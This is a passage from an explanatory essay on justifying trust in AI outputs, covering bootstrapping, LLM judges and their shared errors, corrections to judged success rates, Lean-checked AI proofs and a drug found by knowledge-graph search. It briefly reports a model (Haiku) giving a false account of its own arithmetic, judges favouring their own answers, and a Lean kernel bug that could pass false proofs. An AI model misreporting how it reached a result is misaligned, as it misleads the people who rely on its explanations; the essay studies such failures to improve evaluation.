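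Roxanne would have recorded ten matches whatever the gauge was like, because she used the gauge to find out how much fuel there was. Her record therefore gives a likelihood ratio of

P(ten matches | reliable gauge) / P(ten matches | broken gauge) = 1 / 1 = 1.

By Bayes's rule, we multiply the prior odds that the gauge is reliable by this ratio to get the odds after the test. Because the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, and a thousand more readings wouldn't change them either.

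A dipstick reading, by contrast, can support the gauge because it could also have counted against it. Suppose the gauge and the dipstick each have five marks. A working gauge matches the dipstick 95 percent of the time, and a broken one matches it only by luck, 20 percent of the time. Each match multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, so three matches turn even odds into about 107 to 1. A mismatch would have multiplied the odds by 0.05 / 0.80, or 1/16.

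Titelbaum complains that philosophers say very little about what makes a check like this "independent". Using a separate object is not enough to make it so. If a mechanic had marked the dipstick by copying the gauge, the two would agree even if the gauge always read a quarter of a tank too high.

Titelbaum turns the idea of a test that cannot fail into a definition. An investigation of a claim is "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

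- The investigator has no justification for the claim at the start.
- The investigator knows in advance that nothing will turn up to justify rejecting it.
- The investigator knows in advance that, if the claim is true, they will end up justified in believing it.

In Titelbaum's example, a king hears a rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is true, and to invent convincing ones if it is not. The rumour is true, so every story the king hears is true. Even so, he should not be able to gain justification for believing the rumour just by ordering evidence in its favour.

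Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because people know that they are conscious even though the process that gives them this knowledge could never give the answer "no". Titelbaum replies that this is not a no-lose investigation, because nobody starts it without justification for the answer. Roxanne, by contrast, starts without justification for thinking that her gauge is reliable.

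The diagnosis also depends on Roxanne ignoring everything else she knows. If the gauge still read "full" after a long drive, she would have reason to doubt it. Titelbaum rules out such clues by imagining that her brother drives the car or adds fuel each day before she looks.

This diagnosis is a problem for reliabilism because, on that theory, Roxanne's justification depends on a fact she can't detect. If the gauge were broken, she would not be justified in believing its readings, but everything would seem the same to her. Titelbaum thinks anyone who wants to rule out no-lose investigations without becoming a sceptic probably has to give up either this feature of reliabilism or the principle that people are justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs.

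### Which step is wrong?

Jonathan Weisberg proposed in 2010 to ban what he called feedback. Under his rule, if evidence doesn't make a conclusion probable enough by itself, intermediate conclusions drawn from that evidence can't make up the difference. Roxanne's evidence is a list of ten readings. If she thought there was a 50 percent chance that the gauge was reliable, the list leaves it at 50 percent, and she can't raise it by first inferring ten facts about the tank from those same readings.

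This ban fits the likelihood calculation well, but it applies only to inferred conclusions. An experienced driver may glance at a gauge and believe that the tank is full without inferring it from the needle's position. The fuel level might then count as part of the driver's original evidence. Most beliefs based on eyesight seem to arise in this way, so the ban might not apply to a version of Roxanne who tests her colour vision by looking at coloured objects.

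Barnett blames step 2 instead. On this view, Roxanne should not have trusted the gauge about the fuel before she had some reason to think it reliable, and trusting it about its own reliability is one instance of the same mistake. Barnett supports this by showing the problems with blaming a later step. Suppose Roxanne may believe that the tank is full but not that the gauge was right today. She can see that the gauge reads "full", so it would be strange for her to doubt that the reading is correct, or even to have no opinion. That leaves belief as the only reasonable attitude. Similarly, if she may believe that the gauge made no mistakes in ten days, it is hard to explain why she may not expect it to be right tomorrow.

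If Barnett is right, a user with no evidence about a chatbot's reliability should not believe any of its answers, even about the capital of Australia. Few users are in that position, because most have checked some answers or know of people who have.

Barnett also separates bootstrapping from a more direct kind of circularity called self-verification. In one example, Raymond is visiting an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes it.

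Raymond's question is a poor test, but not quite as useless as Roxanne's. A knight or a knave would certainly say "yes", but a fool would say it only half the time. If the three types are equally common, a "yes" raises the chance that the islander is a knight from 1/3 to 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.5), or 40 percent, and raises the chance of a knave by the same amount. Raymond would do better to ask a question whose answer he already knows, such as whether two plus two is four. A knave would say "no", so a "yes" would raise the chance of a knight to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67 percent.

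Asking a chatbot whether it is accurate is like asking the islander whether he is a knight. Having it grade its own answers is more like Roxanne's procedure, except that a chatbot can mark some of its answers wrong.

### Models as judges

Researchers call a language model that grades answers an "LLM judge". A judge that approves correct answers more often than incorrect ones provides some evidence, but how much varies with the judge and the task. In 2023, chemists built ChemCrow, a system that gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Research Agents* that when GPT-4 also graded the results, ChemCrow's developers found it could not reliably distinguish correct ones from flawed ones.

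Taking a majority vote among several judges seems an obvious improvement. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compared such votes with reference answers on five sets of questions. These covered people's preferences between two chatbot responses, invented facts, multiple-choice questions and how well a response followed instructions.

| Question set | Judges | Majority wrong | Majority wrong in the lower-risk half |
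|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 20% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19% | 8% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23% | 6% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 24% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21% | 16% |

If 17 judges were each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong only about 4 percent of the time. Unrelated mistakes would produce the 23 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, only if each judge were right about 59 percent of the time. So either the judges were very weak or they tended to make the same mistakes. Ba and colleagues argue that we should expect shared mistakes because the models' training data may overlap and developers train them towards similar preferences. They also cite earlier studies finding that judges favour their own answers and that models from the same family tend to vote alike. Their own figures do not separate these causes. The 34 percent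 for Chatbot Arena is harder to interpret because people can reasonably disagree about which response is better.

The last column shows the results of a risk score that Ba and colleagues designed to identify unreliable votes without using reference answers. The score rises when the judges' combined preference is nearly even, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict, and, where the data allow, when swapping the order of the answers or rewording the instructions changes the judges' preferences. In one Chatbot Arena case, every judge chose the wrong response, but the score still flagged the vote because the vote was extremely sensitive to the order of the responses. But the researchers needed the reference answers to show that the score works.

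Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, tested individual judges on deliberately altered answers in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026). For one test, they took 16 records of agents at work and had a model edit each so that the agent broke the rules of the task. They edited another 16 so that the agent kept to the rules. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Opus, GPT-4o and Llama correctly accepted 15 of the 16 good records, and Gemini accepted 12. With so few records, most of these differences could be due to chance, and all four models are now out of date. But the design is good because it measures separately how a judge treats good and bad work.

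Some AI systems now carry out research and assess their own results. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate parts of the research process, nearly all based on language models. Developers had released the code for 83 percent of the systems, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38 percent. Nine systems worked in a closed loop, using the results of one round to choose the next. Only one of these had an externally validated check within the loop, and that system predates language-model agents. The researchers warn that their two coders agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about what its developers had released, so the finding about closed loops is less certain.

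### Correcting a judged success rate

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and a judge approves 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. The share of answers that the judge approves is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.76 + 0.18 = 0.94.

A developer who reports the judge's 94 percent approval rate as the success rate overstates the success rate by 14 points. The judge's approval is also very weak evidence that a particular answer is right. Of every 100 answers, the judge approves 94, and 76 of those are right, so an approved answer has an 81 percent chance of being right, compared with 80 percent for answers overall.

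If the developer knows how often the judge approves right and wrong answers, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

true success rate = (share approved − approval rate for wrong answers) / (approval rate for right answers − approval rate for wrong answers).

Here the formula gives (0.94 − 0.90) / (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

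To find the two approval rates, somebody has to establish which answers are right and wrong without relying on the judge. If the judge labels the answers itself, it will have approved 100 percent of the answers it labels right and none of those it labels wrong. The formula then gives (0.94 − 0) / (1 − 0), which is the original 94 percent. In Roxanne's case, the "judge" approves everything, so the formula becomes (1 − 1) / (1 − 1), which is undefined. The labelled answers must also resemble the rest. A judge may catch nearly every mistake in simple arithmetic but miss most mistakes in medical advice, so approval rates measured on one don't apply to the other.

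Correcting a poor judge's scores with expert labels can give an unreliable estimate even when the labels are accurate. If experts label 500 answers and find 100 of them wrong, chance alone could easily make the judge's approval rate for those 100 come out at 93 or 87 percent instead of 90. The corrected success rate would then be 50 or 87.5 percent, respectively. The developer would do better to ignore the judge and use the experts' labels directly, since 400 right answers out of 500 give an estimate of 80 percent with a typical error of about 2 points.

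A better judge makes the correction worthwhile. If it approves only 10 percent of wrong answers, it approves 78 percent of all answers. The same 3-point error in its approval rate for wrong answers then changes the corrected figure only from 80 percent to 79 or 81 percent. The developer can pay experts to label a few hundred answers and use the judge on a hundred thousand more.

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that when an agent consults a second language model and records its reply as an observation, the system treats one model's claim as evidence for another's, although nobody has observed anything new. They call this "semantic laundering" and argue that using a stronger model as the judge does not remove the circularity.

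They are right that passing a claim through a second model doesn't turn it into an observation, but the claim can still be good evidence. Approval from a judge that approves 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9.5, while approval from the judge in the original example multiplies them by only 1.06. The reasoning becomes circular again if our only reason to believe the 10 percent figure is that another model supplied it. Melchior makes a similar point about two thermometers: we can use one to check the other, but without a third source we can't use their readings to establish that both are accurate.

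### Asking the same model again

If nobody can supply labels, a tester can still ask a model the same question several times. Unlike Roxanne's procedure, this can reveal that the model has made an error. If a question has only one right answer and the model gives two different answers, at least one is wrong.

Suppose a model gets 75 questions out of 100 right every time, gives the same wrong answer every time to another 10, and makes a different wrong guess on each run for the other 15. After a few runs, the tester can set aside the 15 guesses. The model is right on 75 of the remaining 85 questions, or 88 percent, so its consistent answers are more likely to be right than its answers overall. But the tester can't find the other 10 mistakes by running the model more times. For those questions, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the gauge.

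Repetition can therefore set an upper limit on a model's success rate, but no lower limit. Two correct answers to the same question always agree, so if a model is right with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability at least p². In this example, two runs agree on 85 percent of the questions, so the success rate can't be higher than the square root of 0.85, or about 92 percent. It could still be zero, because two runs can also agree on a wrong answer.

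The same limit applies to judges. One test by Dev and colleagues gives a judge identical inputs several times and measures how often its scores agree. A judge that always gave full marks would pass. Changing something that should not matter is a harder test because it can reveal mistakes that repetition would miss. A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first may do so on every run, but swapping the answers will expose it. On two of the three question sets where they tried this kind of test, the judges did worst when only the layout changed, such as by adding blank lines or spaces. Even this kind of test can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes however the tester words or arranges the question.

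### Does an explanation need its own explanation?

So far, circularity has been a problem for people who rely on track records. In *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, Durán argues that it is also a problem for transparency, the view that we can justify belief in an algorithm's output by showing how the algorithm produced it. Durán's two objections are a regress and bootstrapping.

The regress comes from Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine an algorithm that classifies skin cancers and a second one that explains its verdicts by the size, shape and colour of the mole. A doctor may find the explanation convincing, but the second algorithm might have left out variables that mattered or grouped cases in a misleading way. It may be just as opaque as the first, so the doctor needs a reason to trust it. If that reason has to be another explanation,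 a third algorithm will be needed to explain the second, and a fourth to explain the third.

Durán, in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, argues that stopping at something simple enough for people to read, such as a short list of rules, makes the justification circular, because an algorithm's own workings are then supposed to justify its output. Durán takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a saliency map of a picture serves as evidence that it shows a husky. A map for the label "transverse flute" supports that label just as well, so the husky map gives no reason to prefer "husky".

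An advocate of causal explanation can accept much of this, because Durán is criticizing the use of explanations to justify belief. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) also distinguishes explaining a model's output from justifying it, and concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Doing the sum was enough to show that Haiku's answer of 95 was right, while the two routes inside the model still explained how it got there.

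This reply is incomplete, however, because an explanation is also a claim, and people need a reason to believe it. Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it had added the numbers. Accepting a model's explanation of its output only because the model gave it is as circular as believing that the islander is a knight because he says he is.

Interventions provide a better reason. Anthropic's researchers derived their explanation of the sum from a second network, also opaque, so Durán's regress seems to apply. But they tested the explanation without a third network, by changing features inside Haiku, and one of its predictions turned out slightly wrong. A test that an explanation can fail is like the dipstick, and we can see whether the explanation passed without understanding the second network.

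The husky example fails for the same reason as Roxanne's test. A map that looks much the same for "husky" and "flute" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it can't favour either label. This is a good objection to that map, but not to every explanation. A researcher could cover the dog's face, then the background, and see which change makes the model stop answering "husky". That would show what the model relied on, but concluding that the picture shows a husky would take further knowledge of dogs.

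Durán could object that the researcher still has to trust the software that makes the changes and their own reading of the results. That is true, but relying on a track record requires trust too. Computational reliabilism, Durán's alternative, relies on indicators such as accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires trusting whoever wrote the answer key. If every trusted source needs support from another source, Durán's theory also faces a regress. If some sources don't need that support, a well-tested method of explanation might be one of them. A reliabilist has a particular reason to allow this, because a method whose explanations usually predict the results of interventions correctly is itself a reliable process.

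Durán also considers a broader kind of transparency that adds information from outside the algorithm, such as facts about the data and the setting in which people use the algorithm. In Durán's view, anyone who gives this information more weight than the algorithm's inner logic has abandoned transparency for a theory like reliabilism. That may be true of justification, but some of this outside information is causal, and people who rely on track records need it too, because whether a check is independent depends on where its errors come from. A dipstick marked from the gauge's readings shares the gauge's errors, and a judge trained on the same texts as the model it grades may share the model's errors. If a company used its own model to write the answer key for a test, the resulting score could look the same as a score from an independent key, and a buyer could tell them apart only by finding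 out how the company made the key.

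## Answers checked without the model: a proof and a drug

A test score is evidence about a new answer only because the model got earlier answers right. People who can check the new answer itself need neither the score nor an account of how the model works. The clearest cases are in mathematics, because a proof contains what a reader needs to check it.

### A conjecture about polynomials

In the late 2000s, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are bits, each either 0 or 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, uses this polynomial as an example:

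f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all possible inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 if x₂ is 1 and not at all if x₂ is 0, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. According to the conjecture, every polynomial whose values stay between 0 and 1 has some bit with an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. v is the variance of the polynomial's values, and d is its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term.

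The conjecture matters for quantum computing. If a quantum computer reads its input T times and then answers yes or no, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, until no remaining bit matters much. If the conjecture is true, this takes few readings for most inputs, so a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

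In autumn 2026, PSI found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it and understood it. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had announced an earlier proof in 2019, which Aaronson publicised in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* before studying it carefully, and which turned out to be wrong.

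### What Lean's certificate establishes

A Lean proof is a file that states a theorem and proves it in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. The result depends only on the file, so it doesn't matter whether the file came from a model that usually fails.

Models usually fail at problems like this. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3 percent, and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate from the announcements.

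Readers hardly need a causal explanation of an answer when the check on it is strict enough. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that DeepMind graded 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5 percent "meaningfully correct". Suppose a new solution from the same source has a 6.5 percent chance of being correct. If an AI judge that approves 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones approves it, that chance rises to about 40 percent. If a checker that accepts just as many right answers, but only one wrong answer in 10,000, accepts it, the chance rises to more than 99.8 percent. Even if only one solution in a hundred were correct, a solution this checker accepted would have about a 99 percent chance of being correct.

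The figure of one in 10,000 is invented. How often Lean misleads people depends on everything they have to trust besides the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI proofs like deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends a tool called Comparator for both. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in one file, and the prover submits a proof in another. Comparator checks that the two statements match exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Users still have to trust Lean's logic, Comparator itself, the sealed environment it runs in, and the kernel.

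Proof checkers can have bugs, so trust in them is not automatic. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted, including a false one. The bug did not affect Comparator, which can also run several independently written kernels, so that a false proof would have to exploit bugs in all of them.

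No kernel can check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives a simple example. If an AI system translates "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers, so division drops the remainder and the system may prove that 3/2 = 1.

Such mismatches are common enough to matter. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of more than 7,500 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have corrected 291 of them. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match the intended problem. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as difficult, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, which is dangerous because someone could prove the weaker statement and seem to have solved the intended problem.

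A good safeguard is to use a statement that other people wrote before anyone had a proof. Mathematicians did this in 2026 to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. For the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a sceptical reader has to check how the file defines terms such as degree, variance and influence, which takes much less work than following the proof.

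### The written proof and the checked one

Most people read a proof in ordinary mathematical language, but Lean checks the formal version, which may be a different argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a false proof of it that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They then asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was good evidence for the theorem but not for the written proof.

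Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One written lemma bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, whereas the closest Lean version needs five. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't verify the written one, not that the written one is wrong. The written and Lean proofs also differed during the work for *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026). The researchers already had a complete Lean proof when they noticed a gap in ChatGPT's written draft. The program that produced the Lean proof had repaired the gap, and they had to translate its work back into ordinary language to find out how.

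A written proof can therefore accompany a correct result without describing how the result was checked, much like Haiku's story about carrying the 1.

### What explains the theorem, and what explains the output

A theorem has no causes, because it is not an event. It would have been true even if no model had looked for a proof. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains its theorem mathematically, in four main steps. A lemma about routing between opposite points leads to a more general routing lemma, which leads to an inequality about weighted pairs of points. That inequality leads to another about influence, from which the conjecture follows. A reader who follows these steps learns why every polynomial the conjecture covers has an influential bit, but nothing about a model's prompts, weights or random draws.

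Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models while preparing their account, so their reading was not fully independent of Anthropic, whose model found the proof. Lean's kernel doesn't have this weakness because it contains no language model.

Explaining the output is a separate and largely unfinished task. Aaronson does not know how much PSI's system added to the Anthropic model. PSI reports that the proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, among others. This describes the mathematics, but the model may have learned these ideas in training, found them in papers during the run or worked them out independently, and the proof looks the same in each case. Researchers could learn more by repeating the run without access to those papers, though they could not easily remove the papers from the model's training.

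Lean's check may be part of the causal explanation too. If PSI would not have announced a proof that Lean rejected, then the check helps explain why the announced proof was valid, much as a factory inspection helps explain why the light bulbs in a shop work. The check doesn't explain why the model wrote this proof rather than another valid one.

### A drug proposed by a search system

No program can certify that a drug works. In early 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI searched for an existing drug that might treat COVID-19, using a knowledge graph, a network of links between diseases, proteins, drugs and other biomedical items. Software had extracted many of the links from scientific papers. This is a search system, not a generative model. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues,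 2021) describes how the company's staff added about 40,000 links from recent coronavirus research. They then queried the graph in rounds, using each result to choose the next query, and settled on baricitinib, an arthritis drug.

Durán gives the reasons shown in the graph. Baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells, and binds to GAK, which may make some viruses less infectious. It also inhibits JAK1 and JAK2, two proteins that pass on inflammatory signals. The drug might therefore act against both the virus and the overactive immune response seen in severe cases. This is probably a faithful explanation of why the drug was proposed, because the researchers were searching these links, but it is incomplete because the experts' choice of questions also helped cause the result.

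Several trials then randomly assigned patients to treatments. The table combines results from *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults*, *Antivirals in COVID-19* and Smith and colleagues.

| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 (1,033 patients) | Remdesivir with or without baricitinib | Recovery about one day sooner with baricitinib |
| COV-BARRIER | Baricitinib or placebo, added to standard care | No clear difference in disease progression, the main measure, but fewer deaths by day 28 |
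| ACTT-4 | Remdesivir with either baricitinib or dexamethasone | No difference in survival without mechanical ventilation by day 29 |
| RECOVERY (8,156 patients) | Usual care with or without baricitinib | 13 percent fewer deaths by day 28 |

The estimated benefit of baricitinib shrank as more evidence came in. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) reports that eight earlier trials together suggested the drug reduced deaths by about two fifths. Including RECOVERY lowered the estimate to one fifth. *Baricitinib for the Management of SARS-CoV-2-Infected Patients* (Manoharan and Lee, 2022) pooled four trials and estimated a reduction of 26 percent, with a range of uncertainty from 6 to 42 percent. These trials also differed from one another more than chance would easily explain.

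Because patients were assigned the drug at random, these results are differences in rates under intervention. They are good evidence that baricitinib saves lives, regardless of how it was picked as a candidate. But the trials did not test the reasons shown in the graph. Deaths could have fallen because baricitinib calmed the immune system, because it kept the virus out of cells, or for both reasons. The ACTT-4 result fits the first explanation, since dexamethasone also reduces inflammation and did about as well, but it does not rule out an antiviral effect. A more direct test would compare baricitinib with a drug that inhibits the same JAK proteins but not AAK1 or GAK.

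### Why a faithful explanation of a reliable model is not enough

The graph's account could faithfully explain a successful proposal even if the antiviral effect never helped a patient. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this gap is general. Let f be the phenomenon, h a model of it and g an explanation of the model. Scientists test reliability by comparing the outputs of h with the outcomes of f, and they test faithfulness by comparing g with h. But they often want to know the structure of f, meaning its causes and mechanisms. Neither test takes that structure as an input, so even perfect scores on both can't establish it.

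Oh and Jin work through increasingly difficult cases. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers labeling the left and right sides of the image. As with the face classifier, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

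Tests at new hospitals can't expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. If sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones, a model that responds to the disease and a model that responds to the position will make the same predictions on every available image. To tell the two models apart, researchers need an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They could edit an existing image or look for a ward that positions everyone alike, but to do either they must already know something about the disease.

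Even a model that is right about every possible input may work differently from the phenomenon it predicts. If a model perfectly predicted the sums children write down, a faithful explanation of the model might describe the two parallel routes Haiku uses to add, even though the children carry the 1.

Oh and Jin argue that even if developers built the right causal structure into a model from the start, it would come from the developers' assumptions, not from the tests. It would also leave open how the model carries out each step.

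Oh and Jin concede to reliabilists that someone can be justified in believing that a model's prediction is roughly right without any account of why. They object only to drawing conclusions about mechanisms. They also allow that a model can suggest possible mechanisms, provided that other knowledge gives scientists a reason to take them seriously. BenevolentAI's account of baricitinib fits this description.

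Oh and Jin go too far in claiming that credentials cannot justify a true belief if scientists would have had the same credentials for a false one. They accept that a weather model's record can justify believing its next forecast, yet that record is the same whether the forecast turns out right or wrong. The argument works better in terms of likelihoods. If two mechanisms would produce identical outcomes, accurate predictions have a likelihood ratio of 1 and favour neither, though they can still count against a mechanism that would have produced different outcomes.

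### When nobody can check the answer

Formal checking works only for claims that people can state in a formal language, and translating a known proof is often laborious. Of the 2,923 solved problems in the Formal Conjectures library, only 42 percent have a known formal proof. When a proof has not been formalized, experts must read it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project, First Proof, in which 30 referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three assigned to each. Referees would have to repeat this work for every new system.

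Trials take even longer. BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib in early 2020, and the RECOVERY results appeared in a journal in July 2022. Many proposals never reach a trial. Smith and colleagues mention another knowledge graph, which produced a list of 41 approved drugs for COVID-19. Of these, steroids showed some benefit and hydroxychloroquine generally did not. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tested the others against COVID-19 in randomized trials, so nobody could say how often that system was right. BenevolentAI's success with one drug isn't enough to calculate its success rate either.

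There is nothing to compare some outputs with. Durán notes that the phenomena scientists study are often out of reach in time or space. A forecast for 2060 may be useful only if people act on it long before they can check it.

In such cases, people have to rely more on knowledge of causes. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe baricitinib for COVID-19 in spring 2020 had no trial results for the disease, but could consider what researchers already knew about JAK proteins and inflammation, and how the drug had affected people with arthritis. Knowledge of causes also helps people judge whether a track record applies to a new task. Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepts, and a lawyer then asks it for a legal argument. Even a nearly perfect record in mathematics would be weak evidence that the legal argument is sound, because that training never penalised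 the model for legal arguments that were persuasive but wrong.
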